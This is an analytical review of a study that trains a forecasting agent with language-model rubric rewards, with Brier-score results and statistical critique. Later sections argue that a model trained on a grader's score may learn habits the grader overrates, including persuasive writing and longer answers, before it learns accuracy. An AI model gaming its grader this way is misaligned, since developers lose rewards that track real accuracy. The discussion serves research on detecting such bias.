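*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* removes outcomes from the reward. The language model GLM-5.2 judges how well the agent searched, checked its sources, reasoned, chose a probability and kept its notes. Each of these five areas has three criteria, which the judge marks 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is the share of available points the agent earns. If the agent fabricates a fact or drifts to a different question, the reward is −1 regardless of its marks. The judge is not given the question's resolution, and its instructions forbid it to make its own forecast.

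The agent has 35 billion parameters and keeps a notebook. When it finishes a line of research, it writes down its evidence and current probabilities, and the system deletes the raw search results. The judge scores each stretch of work between notebook entries separately. The developers first trained the model to imitate 4,730 stretches of work that had passed a check for errors, then ran reinforcement learning with PPO or GRPO on 680 questions, with four rollouts per question. They also tried the same rubric on agents without a notebook, where the judge gave one score for the whole rollout.

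The table gives Brier scores on 229 ForecastBench questions and on 126 Polymarket questions that resolved within days. Two of the Polymarket scores are calculated here from the reported differences between them and the market's score.

| Model | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no notebook | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, notebook | not tested | 0.193 |
| Imitation only, notebook | 0.192 | 0.162 |
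| Imitation, then PPO on the rubric, notebook | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Imitation, then GRPO on the rubric, notebook | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| PPO on the rubric, no notebook | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| GRPO on the rubric, no notebook | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Market price | | 0.134 |

The best model beat several much larger ones, including GPT-5.5, but not the market. On the Polymarket questions, most of its improvement over the untrained model came from the notebook and the imitation stage, before any rubric reward. The PPO stage then improved the score by 0.015, which is about 1.7 standard errors if the forecasts before and after that stage typically differ by 10 percentage points. The improvement on ForecastBench is larger, at 0.041. It would stay above two standard errors even if the forecasts differed by 20 percentage points, as long as the 229 questions provided as much information as at least 95 independent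 ones (own arithmetic).

The best model made 26 Polymarket forecasts with more than 90% confidence, and all were right. The paper presents this as a sign of better calibration, but a forecaster who is right 95% of the time would have about a one-in-four chance of getting all 26 right (own arithmetic).

Rubric rewards can teach habits that outcome rewards would take very long to teach. In one rollout, the agent gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a certain week, because it had found a daily high of $189.33. It later read that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its forecast in steps to 45%. The event did not happen. A judge can recognise from a single question that checking which prices count is useful. A judge is also well suited to penalising fabricated evidence, which is wrong however the question resolves.

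The rubric is much less informative about the probability itself. Two careful rollouts may end at 60% and 70% with equally defensible explanations and earn the same reward, although one of them carries a penalty of 0.01. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that coherent reasoning can lead to a conclusion its own steps don't support, and that this is especially hard to detect before the outcome is known. The judge may also miss the same errors as the forecaster, since both are language models probably trained on much of the same material.

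Market errors can also enter through the rubric, because the judge's instructions accept a market price as a basis for a probability. One agent gave a 4% chance that a television episode would include the word "leprechaun", then raised it to 95% after learning that a main character was half-leprechaun and finding a high price on Polymarket. Using both was sensible, and the word did come up, but because the rubric accepts forecasts based on market prices, its results don't measure judgement independent of the market.

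A rubric that ignores outcomes does avoid one problem of outcome-based training. When GRPO divides Brier rewards by their spread, it pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%. The GRPO runs here also divided by the spread of rewards, but this could not cause the same push because the rewards did not depend on whether the event happened.

The paper's theorem about reduced variance gives little assurance about this rubric because it assumes a perfect judge. Its extension to imperfect judges covers only the update for one stretch of work. Averaging over many questions reduces the noise from outcomes but not a judge's consistent error, just as it doesn't remove consistent error in the market price. The developers didn't train a version on outcomes, or on a mixture of outcomes and rubric scores, so the results show that training on the rubric can work but not that it works better than training on outcomes.

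### Whether noise favours approval

Since a rubric score barely measures whether the exact probability is right, a developer might add it to an outcome reward. Outcome noise could arguably make this go wrong. The grader's score arrives quickly and varies little from one grading to the next, while the outcome arrives late and is mostly luck. A model trained on the sum may therefore learn to score well with the grader before it learns to forecast accurately. This argument is inferred from the properties of the two rewards, and neither Levy nor the rubric study tested it.

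Outcomes are slow only for questions that are still open. Turtel and colleagues used 10,000 resolved questions, so the outcome was available as soon as the model answered. A grader is no faster on such questions, but their number is limited because the model must not already know the answers.

The claim that graders are steadier is more convincing. A language model may give different marks on a second reading, but a developer can ask it ten times and average the results, which isn't possible with an election that happens only once. However, averaging removes only the part of the model's error that changes between readings, so the average can still be wrong.

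The expected update includes both the grader's score and the Brier score from the first step, so noise in either reward makes its effect less reliable but doesn't delay the average effect. Suppose one habit raises the grader's mark by one step on one of the fifteen criteria, a gain of 0.033, and has no effect on accuracy. Another habit removes a 10-point error, which improves the Brier score by 0.01 when the hidden probability is 50%. If unrelated differences between rollouts make the grader's scores vary by 0.1, the first habit's average benefit is two standard errors above zero after 36 questions. The second habit's benefit takes 400 questions to reach that level, even if the grader adds no noise to that comparison (own arithmetic). After 100 questions, the model would probably have picked up the first habit, while the second could have been either reinforced or discouraged.

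Reducing the grader's weight makes the first habit spread more slowly, but it doesn't make outcomes less noisy. Some ways of combining the rewards would make the problem worse. If a developer divides each reward by its own standard deviation to put them on the same scale, the noisier reward loses most of its influence. In this example, the habit that pleases the grader would then have over three times the expected effect of the accurate habit per standard deviation of reward. That is about the same ratio as before, and it would be much higher if the grader's scores varied less.

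The two rewards can also conflict permanently. Suppose a habit raises the grader's reward by 0.033 but makes forecasts 10 points worse, which lowers the outcome reward by 0.01. With equal weights, the total reward rises by 0.023, and training reinforces the habit however many questions there are. Training discourages the habit only if the grader's weight is less than about 0.3 times the outcome weight (own arithmetic). The grader's error and the chosen weights cause the problem, and noise only makes it harder for the developer to notice.

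The rubric study contains two hints of such a conflict. PPO without the notebook worsened the Polymarket score from 0.221 to 0.238, although it used the same rubric. If forecasts typically moved by 10 points, that change is about 1.9 standard errors (own arithmetic), so luck could explain it, as could problems with the training itself. Responses also became longer, by 14% under PPO and 24% under GRPO, even though the judge was instructed not to reward length. The extra length was mostly reasoning, which may have been useful. The GRPO model, whose responses were longer, had worse Brier scores than the PPO model but did better on FutureX, where the developers measured length.

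### Checking a grader against outcomes

Developers can check a grader for bias by taking pairs of rollouts on resolved questions and seeing whether the rollout it rates higher also gets the better Brier score. This check compares two forecasters, so it needs as many questions as any other such comparison. If the grader rates forecasts that are 10 percentage points off above correct ones, and the hidden probabilities are 50%, detecting the bias with 80% power takes about 780 questions. Extra rollouts or repeated gradings don't lower this number, because they add no resolutions.

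Checking a price is somewhat easier if its error is the same everywhere, since the developer can compare the average price with the share of questions that resolve yes. If the price is 45% and the hidden probability is 40%, detecting the error with 80% power takes about 750 questions (own arithmetic). Outcomes become the better guide after 96 questions, but the developer cannot reliably show this until about 750. If prices are too high for elections and too low for sport, the developer needs about 750 questions of each kind.

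The check is still worth making, because one set of resolved questions can test a grader that developers then use in many training runs. The set can include old questions that would be unsuitable for training. But a check made before training covers only the kinds of answer graded at that point. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well, so the model may learn to give answers that the grader overrates and the check didn't include. To detect this, the developer would have to repeat the check with the trained model's answers.

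Market prices are less likely than a judge's scores to reward approval. Traders expect to lose money if they push a price in the wrong direction, and past outcomes have already penalised those who did. The forecasting model also can't change the price by arguing for its forecast, as it might sway a judge that reads its reasoning, so training on prices doesn't reward persuasive writing. Prices can still have persistent errors, and a model trained on them learns those errors.

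A steady reward does no harm if it tracks accuracy. The rubric-trained models scored better, which suggests that a rubric can track accuracy well enough to help, at least over 680 questions of training. How closely the rubric tracks accuracy matters more as training continues. A grader that correctly scores a forecast of 60% above one of 90%, but can't distinguish 60% from 70%, will improve a poor forecaster and then stop being useful, or start rewarding differences in style. Further gains in accuracy would then have to come from rewards based on outcomes, when the remaining errors are small and take the most questions to detect.
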